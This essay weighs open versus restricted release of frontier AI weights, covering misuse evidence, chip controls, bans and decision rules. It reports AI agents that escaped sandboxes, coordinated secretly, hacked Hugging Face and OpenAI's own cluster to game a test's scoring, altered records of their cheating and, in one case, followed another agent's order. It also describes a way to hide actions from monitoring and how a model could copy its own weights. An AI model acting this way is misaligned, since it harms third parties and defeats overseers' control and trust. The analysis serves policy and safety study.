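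The trial may be more informative about open models than about closed ones. Its participants used closed models with the filters off, which is roughly what someone gets by downloading weights. If open models trail closed models in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, they probably reached the level of the trial's models in the first half of 2026. On that assumption, the trial indicates that a free model could not do much for a novice around then. By the end of 2026 open models were better, and no comparable trial had tested them.

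### How quickly open models learn to hack

Evidence on cyberattacks is more recent. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute estimates from tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro that Chinese open models trail the frontier by four to seven months. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the tests included simulated networks, that the open models are much cheaper to run, and that defenders have less time to prepare. The models OpenAI tested in August 2025 made no progress in such networks without hints, so a reassuring result about one release may not apply to releases a year later.

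AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later tested Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 was better at offensive tasks than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. It could not complete the hardest stages of an attack on the Chrome browser's code. Its safeguards did not block the requests, so it helped with everything it was capable of doing.

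For a few months, an attacker who wants the strongest model has to use a service whose operator may notice him. After that, he can download an equally good model and use it unobserved. The release adds danger to the extent that the service would have stopped him, and nobody knows how often that happens. Companies check code for flaws every day, and an attacker's request to do so can look exactly like theirs. Kapoor and colleagues therefore doubted that closed services could reliably tell the two apart.

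In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) think that the largest open models mainly help attackers who are already well resourced, because running and modifying them takes skill and expensive computers. But attackers can rent the computers by the day, so the expense is a smaller obstacle than it sounds. The need for skill may be a larger obstacle, at least until someone else publishes a modified version.

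These tests show what models can do in a laboratory, but there is much less evidence of what criminals have done with open models. Casper and colleagues mention altered text models built for malicious tasks, and report that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child abuse. Because downloaded copies are hard to track, a lack of reported attacks is only weak evidence that attacks are rare.

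### When attackers and defenders have the same model

Whether a widely available model helps attackers or defenders more depends partly on how much of each side's work is thinking. To use invented figures, suppose that finding a software flaw and writing a fix takes 10 days, and testing and installing the fix takes another 4. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the total falls from 14 days to 5. The same AI would speed up a vaccine much less. If design takes 60 days, and trials, manufacturing and delivery take 400, the total falls only from 460 days to 406.

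Defences are also easier to copy in software than in biology. A corrected program costs almost nothing to copy, so one repair can protect millions of computers. A virus spreads by itself, but somebody has to make, ship and inject every dose of the vaccine. Amodei expects biology to favour attackers for similar reasons.

Defenders do not always have the advantage in software, however. An attack can consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI might cut the attacker's time from 14 days to less than 2 while the repair still takes 5. The defender then needs a head start, for example by using the model before its public release. Once the weights are out, a company that installs fixes automatically may be safe while a hospital with old equipment remains vulnerable. If nobody can update the equipment without replacing it, repair is nearly as slow as vaccination.

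Attackers in biology also have to do slow physical work, and most participants in the novice trial failed at it, with or without AI. This gives some protection, but an attacker with a contagious virus has to succeed only once, while defenders have to reach whole populations. Societies can also prepare defences other than vaccines in advance, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

The argument for giving defenders open models is strongest in software. Its best-known example is Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 to analyze the July 2026 intrusion. The company says closed models had refused much of that work. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports a different explanation from Philip Rathle, chief technology officer of the software company Neo4j, who said Hugging Face could not get access to sufficiently capable frontier models. Rathle doesn't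 work for Hugging Face, so his account deserves less weight, and the two accounts may describe the same problem.

If refusals were the problem, closed developers could fix much of it by giving trusted security teams versions that refuse less. But a company under attack can't wait for approval, so its security team would need access beforehand. Developers would also still decide whom to trust, and in this case the attacking agents belonged to one of those developers. An open model avoids both problems because defenders can use it without a developer's approval.

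GLM-5.2 was good enough for the job even though it was months behind the best closed models in AISI's tests, so the example doesn't show that the newest models have to be open. A developer also can't publish a model that helps only people like Hugging Face's staff. They wanted a model that would examine an attack without refusing, but a model like that can also help with attacks, as Kimi K3 did in the government tests.

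### Faults that nobody can correct

All of this concerns people who want to do harm, but a misaligned model can do harm even if its users are careful and well-meaning. There is much less evidence on whether publishing weights makes that more likely. Kapoor and colleagues left AI takeover out of their analysis as speculative. Tse and colleagues left out loss of control because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does, and they say they will add it if the evidence changes. Their framework comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, which develops the GLM models and has a commercial interest in the question. Nobody has lost control of an AI system on a catastrophic scale, so the lack of evidence is little help in judging which kind of release would make that more likely.

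Publishing weights helps people look for faults. Some research into how a model works internally requires examining its parameters, which an API doesn't allow. When DeepSeek published R1, independent researchers could study the safety of a model near the frontier without asking a company's permission. What they learn may also apply to closed models built in a similar way. Kapoor and colleagues add that publishing weights makes such scrutiny possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it.

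Releasing a model's weights makes its faults harder to correct. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done the same with gpt-oss, whose weights people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

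The fault may also spread, because many products are built on a few open models. Tse and colleagues give the example of a model that behaves differently when it detects monitoring. Every product built on that model could have the same fault, and each operator would have to fix it separately. Operators can also introduce faults by accident, since fine-tuning a model on harmless data sometimes weakens its safety training. A bank that adapts a model to its own paperwork may not realise that it needs to test the model's safety again.

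Closed models have a related weakness. If hundreds of millions of people use one model, a fault in it exposes them all at once. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to produce more variety, because people adapt them in different ways, so a single fault is less likely to affect everything at once. That variety is an advantage if the fault does its damage before anyone notices it, but if there is time to respond, it is better to have a developer who can correct every copy.

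Letting vetted researchers download weights would give them much of the benefit of open weights, though developers might exclude their harshest critics. Unrestricted release creates most of the copies that nobody can correct. These copies matter little while models are too weak to do much harm on their own, but the same faults become more dangerous as models become more capable. Outside research is especially useful while models are still weak, because people can still learn from mistakes.

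Public weights would also remove one obstacle for an AI system trying to escape human control. To run elsewhere, an open model could download its own weights, whereas a closed model would first have to get them, perhaps a terabyte or more, past its developer's security. The open model would still need a powerful server and a way to pay for it, so the companies that rent out AI chips might be the only ones able to notice.

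## Can a few developers keep powerful AI contained?

Restricting powerful AI to a few companies can reduce catastrophic risk only if those companies control their own systems. They also have to keep everyone else from getting the same capability by stealing a model, imitating it or building one as capable. Events in 2026 provided evidence on both points.

### The July intrusion

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training several research models in sandboxes. It did not plan to release the models, and many of the agents had no permission to use the internet or contact one another. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to do both. One agent left a note for others on 12 May, and another reached the internet on 26 May. By 4 July, the agents' activity had crashed an internal service that supplied the sandboxes with software. OpenAI's security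 team rebuilt the service, which incidentally deleted the agents' messages, and the company resumed testing how well its models could hack.

In one test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board and asked for help. Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, later investigated. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had used the board by 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

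The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of at least one, and obtained some private data and login credentials. They had already taken over part of someone's application on Modal, a cloud company. After 13 July they turned to OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's security systems flagged unusual activity only on 19 July, and the company worked out the next day that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face.

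The agents were trying to cheat. Within hours they had found a way to produce the codes without breaking into anything, but they concluded from a published paper about the test that the scoring program would check how they got each code. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the program did not make that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

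Yann LeCun said the agents had done exactly what OpenAI asked, but several wrote in their reasoning that an attack on a real company was probably outside their task. Some refused to take part, and one hesitated but went ahead after another agent told it to. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that the agents tried to alter records of their cheating but rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. LeCun was right that the sandboxes were badly flawed, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security.

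OpenAI also missed chances to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that one of the company's teams had noticed the messages and the unauthorised internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise what was going on. OpenAI already had software that reads agents' reasoning and raises an alarm, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

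Outsiders learned much of this only because OpenAI gave them access. The three investigators spent six days at the company and received about 1,300 transcripts. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI chose which questions they could study and could remove confidential details from their report. Almost everything they saw dated from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation did not cover the earlier events in training, the later attack on OpenAI's network or the quality of its safeguards. They also admit that while editing, they considered that the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators.

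### The power to stop

To someone who distrusts closed laboratories, these events show that keeping a model inside one company does not contain it. OpenAI had never offered customers the research model behind most of the attack, yet the company failed to notice what its agents were doing until after the victim had gone public.

Supporters of the restricted route can point to OpenAI's response. It locked away the model's weights and paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models it meant to release. In late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. In September another research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training resumed on 1 October, after the company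 barred internet access and had teams of agents look for ways out. Anthropic's response to the June export order had already shown that a company can withdraw a closed model from every customer in one evening.

Nobody could do this with a published model, which also lacks the protections of a service. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often the model would attack infrastructure, and found that the instructions and software used in ChatGPT could reduce these attacks more than a hundredfold. This is the company's own measurement, but it suggests that a model can be much more dangerous without such protections. OpenAI itself had run the model without them.

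The July failure happened before any release, so a company that planned to publish its weights could have had the same accident while testing them. Closed models have a real advantage after release, because their developer can still shut them down. The incident is mainly evidence against letting closed developers supervise themselves, which most advocates of restricting powerful AI to a few developers do not propose.

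The ability to stop also helps only if companies use it. OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported several new weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not checked the fixes. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents.

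A company that pauses alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. On 28 July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to deliberately pace automated AI development, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Open letters about AI development*. They included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. People this senior probably asked for the government's help because they doubt that their companies can slow down enough without it.

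### Whether development alone can do harm

Jeremy Howard argues against licensing partly because, he claims, a model does nothing until somebody connects it to something, so developing one harms nobody. But OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission during training, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face. The training may also have encouraged what they did later. OpenAI found that one training run reinforced attempts to probe systems beyond the assigned task, and that these attempts became more common during the run. The attack took place during an evaluation, which is also part of development.

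A defender of Howard can reply that OpenAI did connect its model to other systems, since it gave the agents tools, computers to run code on, and access to a service connected to the internet. On this reading, OpenAI was using the model and was responsible for the results, just as a hospital would be. This is a fair reading of Howard's words, and he is still right that a model that only predicts text on a disconnected computer harms nobody.

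But the reply mostly erases Howard's distinction between development and use. Agents now learn by using tools, so much of what a laboratory does before release counts as use in his sense. Rules about use would have to apply inside the laboratory, and someone would have to check its sandboxes and monitoring during training. Howard could rely on liability instead, but liability applies only after the damage and would help little if the damage were catastrophic.

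### Theft, distillation and foreign developers

If others could soon copy or match the leading laboratories' models, even perfect control of the laboratories' own agents would gain only a short delay. The most direct way to copy a model is to steal its weights. The July incident suggests that an AI agent might one day do this itself, since agents that can take over a research cluster have already got past much of the developer's security. OpenAI mentions no stolen weights in its summary, but says it has tightened control over who can access its model weights.

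American officials have complained more about distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an existing model's answers. This requires no break-in, because any company that sells a model's answers gives its customers material they could use for training. The company can block accounts that send suspiciously many requests, but a copier can spread the requests over many accounts, and a large business may send just as many for ordinary reasons. The only complete protection is to keep the model from the public, but then nobody outside the company can use or examine it.

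Nobody outside the laboratories involved knows how much Chinese models owe to distillation. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, called it a form of intellectual-property theft, but Axios treated the allegations as unproven. The open letter that Microsoft published in July defended distillation as a widely used technique and asked policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. According to Axios, advocates of open models fear that laws against distillation could restrict independently developed models.

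Limits on chip sales are meant to slow independent development. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites Epoch AI figures showing that the United States had roughly three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI computing clusters in 2025, and China about 15 per cent. The limits have not stopped Chinese laboratories. DeepSeek trained R1 under severe restrictions, and in December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips. At roughly $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, which would be useful to a laboratory but is far fewer than the largest data centres contain.

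The American government has also loosened the controls itself. A LessWrong post reports that in December 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25 per cent fee. Some critics, such as those at Just Security, think such controls can no longer determine who leads in AI but still accept that the controls may buy time.

It is hard to say how much time the chip controls buy. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model released about six months earlier, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A gap of this size could mean that the controls work well or that they hardly matter, because nobody knows how far behind the Chinese laboratories would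 be with all the chips they wanted.

Chinese open models also help developers elsewhere. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, was built on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship model on Alibaba's Qwen. Neither developer had to train a large model from scratch, distil an American one or steal anything.

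### What a ban would require

A government that cannot stop foreign laboratories from publishing weights might try to stop its own residents from using them. In *Where the Weight Lies* (Lawfare, November 2026), Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers asked what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it.

Stopping American companies from publishing new frontier models would be the easiest part, because these companies are few and well known. Courts might still object, though. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, which the American constitution protects. He argues that any licensing system should include protections for speech in case weights do count as speech.

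The US government cannot license Moonshot or DeepSeek, but it can restrict Americans' dealings with them. In 2025, the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List. SiliconANGLE says this would in effect have barred American companies from using the laboratories' models without a licence. In July 2026, Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that the administration was almost certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list.

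Once weights are public, a government has to act against the people who store or run copies. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that this would work better than critics expect, because anyone who wants a dangerous model must get it from a platform such as Hugging Face or run it on computers from companies like Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which a ban can reach. It adds that countries that outlaw guns still benefit even though some criminals keep theirs.

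The claim that criminals would have to use these services is mostly right about the largest models, since few criminals own a machine that can run Kimi K3. But it is too strong in general, because people can pass copies to one another directly, as they did with the first Llama. The government could order cloud companies not to run Kimi K3, though the companies would then have to inspect what their customers run, and customers could disguise a banned model by altering it. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) likewise thinks controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

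Altered models would also make it hard to define what the law forbids. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would apply to an American company that runs one on its own servers, or to a version improved by an American start-up and later hosted in Europe. A broad rule would cover thousands of harmless products, but developers could easily avoid a narrow one by retraining the model slightly.

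Enforcement would also get harder over time. Gomes cites an estimate that the cost of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. A model with a dangerous capability may need a rented server when the ban begins but later run on a desktop computer, and then orders to cloud companies will no longer help.

A ban would therefore mainly restrict businesses that obey the law, as Amodei warned, though it could still prevent some attacks by people who would give up if a model were hard to get.

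### Whether restriction moves use out of sight

Gomes argues that a ban could make matters worse. He expects that many people who cannot use powerful models legally would use them secretly or turn to providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can check what they do. The poorer countries that depend most on open models would become more dependent on foreign cloud companies.

His evidence is indirect. The chip-smuggling case shows that people evade export controls on hardware, not that they secretly use banned models. He also cites a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 per cent said their organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using forbidden AI tools. But using a public service that an employer has banned is very different from running an illegal model. The 69 per cent figure also combines suspicion with evidence, and the survey doesn't measure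 how many employees obeyed the bans.

An invented example shows what Gomes would have to establish. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model through hosting companies, which catch 300 of them and miss 700. If a ban makes 800 people give up and the other 200 continue undetected, there are fewer undetected attackers than before. If only 200 give up, 800 continue undetected, and the ban has made things worse. A ban therefore reduces the number of undetected attackers only if it discourages more people than the hosts would have caught. This condition seems fairly easy to meet for open weights, because hosts already can't detect people who run a model on their own machines.

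Gomes proposes regulating open models through chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing and limit large jobs that have not been checked. An international body similar to the one that inspects nuclear facilities would provide oversight. This would let developers publish weights while large-scale use is still monitored, but it would also give whoever runs the system great power over computing everywhere. Gomes acknowledges that older chips lack these features and that the proposal raises civil liberties problems.

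### The law in late 2026

American policy encourages open models more than it restricts them. In May 2025, the Commerce Department moved to withdraw a rule limiting exports of advanced model weights. By August 2026, the government's voluntary review of frontier models exempted American open-weight models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests Chinese open models, but its published findings do not prevent downloads. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios noted at the time that the government had no detailed safety standards for American models.

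Congress was considering measures with different aims. The Open-Source AI Leadership Act passed a House subcommittee on 1 September 2026 (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee*, 2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to promote the use of American open models. The department would also have to assess models from foreign adversaries for risks such as censorship, weak safeguards against misuse and help with biological weapons, then publish a comparison with American models. The summary from Evans, the bill's sponsor, mentions no ban. The bill still had to pass the full committee and both houses of Congress.

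Two weeks later, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted a bill that would give AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Blocking an open-weight model would be useful only before it is published.

The government already had considerable power over closed models. It never published the June order against Anthropic, and The National Law Review could not find it in the Federal Register, where the government publishes its rules. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron warned that such power would hurt American AI companies and the countries that depended on them. Using it too often could therefore push foreign customers towards Chinese open models.

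The European Union regulates open models but does not ban them. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. By a common rule of thumb, that is about enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens. Developers of models above this level must assess and reduce serious risks. Article 53 excuses developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

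Gomes points out a weakness in this approach, which is that someone who modifies a published model takes on the developer's duties only if the change is significant, but removing safeguards takes very little computing power. The law therefore covers the laboratory that trained the model much better than the person who later makes it dangerous. Authorities can still punish that person for a crime if they can find them.

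### What one country can still choose

The United States can stop its own companies from releasing frontier weights, but if Chinese laboratories kept releasing theirs, CAISI's estimates suggest that anyone could download a model of similar ability six to eight months later. Until then, American companies and their government would have the strongest models to themselves. The United States would accept this greater concentration of power in return for a delay that would protect people only if the companies controlled their own agents better than OpenAI did in July.

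A longer delay would require China to cooperate or to hold models back for its own reasons. Xi Jinping publicly encouraged open-source AI in July 2026, but Uren reported the same month that Beijing was considering export restrictions on Chinese AI technology, including open-weight models. Homeland Security Newswire adds that China's standards body had begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse them. With DeepSeek now prepared to withhold its most dangerous models, developers could stop releasing open frontier models without any agreement between the two governments. The strongest AI would then belong to a few companies in two rival countries, with nobody able to supervise them all.

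Even without China's help, the United States has some influence over who can run the largest models at scale, because so many of the world's AI chips are on its territory. It could stop a criminal from renting enough computing power to run thousands of copies of a published model, but not someone with a few powerful machines of their own. This influence will shrink as models become cheaper to run and other countries build more data centres.

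## Is the choice a wager?

A government that forbids its companies to publish frontier weights risks concentrating power, and one that allows publication risks misuse and loss of control. A choice is a wager only if its outcome is uncertain, either side could bring a serious loss, and no option avoids both losses. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella on a cloudy day isn't a wager, because even though you don't know whether it will rain, you can't lose much either way.

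Hardly anyone in this dispute claims to know how advanced AI will turn out. People disagree about how large the losses from open-source AI and from concentrated control would be, how likely each is, and whether a careful policy could avoid both.

### Comparing the two routes

Let *m* be the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned or misused AI, and let *p* be the chance of lasting rule by a few. Each route has its own *m* and *p*. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that at most one of these outcomes happens. The expected badness of a route is then *m* times the badness of an AI catastrophe, plus *p* times the badness of rule by a few. The open route is better when

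(*p* restricted − *p* open) × badness of rule by a few > (*m* open − *m* restricted) × badness of AI catastrophe.

The left side is the benefit of openness from making lasting rule by a few less likely, and the right side is the harm from making an AI catastrophe more likely. If openness has both effects, it is the better choice whenever rule by a few is bad enough compared with an AI catastrophe. The table shows how bad rule by a few would have to be in three cases. All the percentages are invented for illustration.

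| Invented case | *m* open | *m* restricted | *p* open | *p* restricted | Openness wins if rule by a few is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release spreads power at a moderate cost in safety | 12% | 8% | 3% | 10% | more than 0.57 times as bad |
| Release is far more dangerous | 20% | 8% | 3% | 10% | more than 1.7 times as bad |
| Release hardly spreads power | 12% | 8% | 9% | 10% | more than 4 times as bad |

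If release spreads power but moderately reduces safety, openness adds 4 percentage points to the chance of an AI catastrophe and takes 7 off the chance of lasting rule by a few. Openness is then the better choice if lasting rule by a few is more than 0.57 times (four-sevenths) as bad as an AI catastrophe. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should choose openness. Someone who thinks rule by a few is only half as bad should choose restriction, even though restriction has the higher total chance of disaster (18 per cent compared with 15). These two people could agree about every fact and still disagree about how bad a lasting tyranny would be, and more tests of AI models will not settle that. Davidson leans towards thinking a human takeover worse than an AI takeover, while many of his critics would consider it much less bad.

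Raising *m* for the open route to 20 per cent represents a factual disagreement about how much danger a release adds. Someone who expects AI to help attackers much more than defenders, perhaps because vaccines take so long to make and distribute, would put *m* closer to 20 per cent. At that level, openness is the better choice only for people who consider rule by a few at least 1.7 times as bad as an AI catastrophe. Better evidence could change this number, such as results from a large trial in which novices tried to make a harmless virus with the latest open models.

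In the last case, release is no more dangerous than in the first, but it lowers the chance of lasting tyranny by only one point. That is roughly what we should expect if Widder, Whittaker and West are right that the real power lies in chips, data and skilled staff. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) partly supports them. It expected open weights to increase competition among companies that build applications, but found the effect on competition among model developers uncertain. The threshold in this case is also very sensitive to *p*, the chance of lasting tyranny, which nobody can estimate to within a point. If *p* for the open route were 8 per cent instead of 9, openness would become the better choice at a ratio of 2, and if it were 9.5 per cent, at a ratio of 8.

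The formula counts all catastrophes as equally bad, though some are much worse than others. An engineered epidemic that killed a fifth of humanity would be terrible, but the survivors could rebuild, which would be impossible after extinction. If the extra danger from publishing weights is mostly misuse, the catastrophes that openness adds may be less bad than those that could happen on either route. Suppose that in the first case, all four added points of risk come from disasters a tenth as bad as extinction. Openness is then the better choice if rule by a few is more than about 0.06 times as bad as extinction. If all four points come from extinction, the threshold is 0.57 again. The choice therefore depends heavily on which catastrophes a release makes more likely, and people who quote a single "chance of doom" leave that out.

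The formula also leaves out ordinary benefits, such as cheaper software, and ordinary harms, such as fraud. This is reasonable if the catastrophes are bad enough to outweigh them. It is harder to defend for a model too weak to cause a catastrophe, and for most models the choice should depend on these ordinary effects.

### Rules for choosing when the odds are unknown

The chance of an AI catastrophe or of lasting AI-enabled rule can't be estimated from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires, because neither has happened. The alternative is to ask experts how likely they think each is.

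For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 risks would cause a catastrophe by late 2030, first if governments and companies carried on as before and then if they took practical, cost-effective precautions.

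| Risk | Business as usual | With practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralised power and unfairly shared benefits | 18.0% | 11% |

These figures don't match the quantities in the formula. Saeri and colleagues counted a financial loss of more than $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far less severe than extinction or permanent tyranny. Their category for centralised power includes unfairly shared benefits, and the first two categories overlap. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths instead of one million, produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as frequencies.

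The larger problem is that the survey asked about the world as a whole and did not compare open with restricted release. The formula needs the difference between the two routes, and an expert may have a view about the total danger without knowing how much of it comes from published weights. Saeri and colleagues give an uncertainty range of 12.1 to 24.8 per cent for the 18 per cent figure, which is wider than any of the differences between the routes in the three invented cases.

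Hendrycks and colleagues want developers to use rigorous cost-benefit analysis to decide whether to release each model, instead of committing to openness in advance. Judging each model separately is sensible. But *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, partly because it doesn't handle unquantifiable harms well. Permanent loss of self-government is such a harm. An analyst can still assign it a number, but the result will mostly reflect the number chosen.

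Under a precautionary rule, people refrain from an action that could cause severe and irreversible harm, even without proof or a probability that it will. The rule supports waiting when a laboratory is about to publish weights. It also supports leaving the law alone when a legislature is about to give a few companies exclusive use of a very powerful technology, which is how Howard uses it. A laboratory that withholds a model may simply be doing nothing, and so need no justification. But a government that can permit or forbid publication has to do one or the other, and people will live with the results either way.

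Another rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Neither route makes extinction or permanent tyranny impossible, since a closed laboratory can lose control of its AI and a dictator can come to power in a world full of open models. The worst outcome is therefore the same on both routes, whichever outcome one considers worst, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

Planners who deal with climate change and natural disasters sometimes use Robust Decision Making. They test each option against many possible futures and look for one that does tolerably well in most of them, rather than the one that does best in the most likely future. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* says it is largely untested whether this method suits frontier AI. This table applies a small version of it to the invented cases, to give some idea of what it can do. Each percentage point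 of risk of AI catastrophe counts as one unit of expected badness. Each point of risk of lasting rule by a few counts as one unit if the two outcomes are equally bad, and two if rule by a few is twice as bad.

| Invented case | Equally bad: open | Equally bad: restricted | Rule twice as bad: open | Rule twice as bad: restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release spreads power at a moderate cost in safety | 15 | 18 | 18 | 28 |
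| Release is far more dangerous | 23 | 18 | 26 | 28 |
| Release hardly spreads power | 21 | 18 | 30 | 28 |

If the two outcomes are equally bad, choosing openness can turn out up to 5 units worse than the best available choice, and choosing restriction up to 3, so restriction is safer for someone who can't tell which case is true. If rule by a few is twice as bad as the other outcome, the figures are 2 units for openness and 10 for restriction, so openness is safer. The method works fairly well when the facts are unknown, provided someone has listed the right possible futures. But its answer depends on how bad rule by a few would be, which the method can't determine.

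### What waiting is worth

Tse and colleagues want developers to set stricter limits on dangerous capabilities for models they plan to publish, because publication is irreversible. Irreversibility is also a reason to wait, since a developer who waits can still publish next year and will know more by then.

For example, suppose a new model has a 90 per cent chance of being safe. Publishing a safe model brings 10 units of benefit, and publishing a dangerous one does 50 units of harm. Publishing immediately is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4 units on average, which is better than never publishing. Now suppose that a year of testing would reveal whether the model is safe, and that the delay would reduce the benefit of a safe model from 10 units to 9. Testing first and publishing only a model that passes is worth 0.9 × 9, or 8.1 units on average, about twice as much as publishing immediately.

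The gain comes entirely from what the developer learns. If the year of testing revealed nothing, waiting would be worth only 3.1 units, because the developer would face the same gamble a year later with a less useful model. Real tests reveal some of what the developer needs to know, but not all of it. Even if the tests are poor, waiting can still be worthwhile because experts can build defences during the year.

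The example also assumes that nothing else changes during the year of waiting, but in that year only the developer can use the model. Suppose that lasting rule by a few would also do 50 units of harm. Waiting is then better than publishing immediately only if the year of exclusive use adds less than about 8 percentage points to the chance of lasting rule. At the speed of progress in 2026, a single year would probably add much less. If AI were doing most AI research and the leader's advantage were growing every month, it could add more. Waiting would then keep open the choice of whether to publish, but might remove the chance to prevent lasting rule by a few.

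Another difficulty is that the option to publish the weights later belongs to the developer, or to a government that has taken control of the developer, rather than to the public. A company that becomes powerful enough during the delay can decide not to publish, and nobody may be able to force it to. An option is worth little to people who depend on someone else to use it, especially if they gain by refusing.

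Howard uses the argument for waiting against regulation too, because bad rules are also hard to undo, and wants society to "preserve optionality". This is a fair warning about permanent licences, but a law, unlike a published model, can have an expiry date. A rule that holds back the most dangerous models for a year, and lapses unless a legislature votes to renew it, keeps more options open than immediate publication or a permanent ban. It no longer does so if the companies that benefit from it can control the vote.

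Waiting also needs cooperation, because a single country's delay lasts only until a foreign laboratory publishes a similar model.

### Who places the bet

Several laboratories can each publish a dangerous model, and a single release is enough to create the risk. The comparison so far has left this out by treating society as one person making one decision.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this leads to too many releases even if everyone means well. Suppose five developers have similar models that would be dangerous to publish. Each developer studies the question carefully and independently, and has only a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about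 41 per cent. With ten developers, it rises to about 65 per cent. In general, if each of *N* developers has a chance *q* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

None of these developers is reckless or greedy, but the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and in a large group the most optimistic estimate is usually too optimistic. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a grazier who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have released rabbits but had not. Austin expected them to do little harm, and they became one of the country's worst pests.

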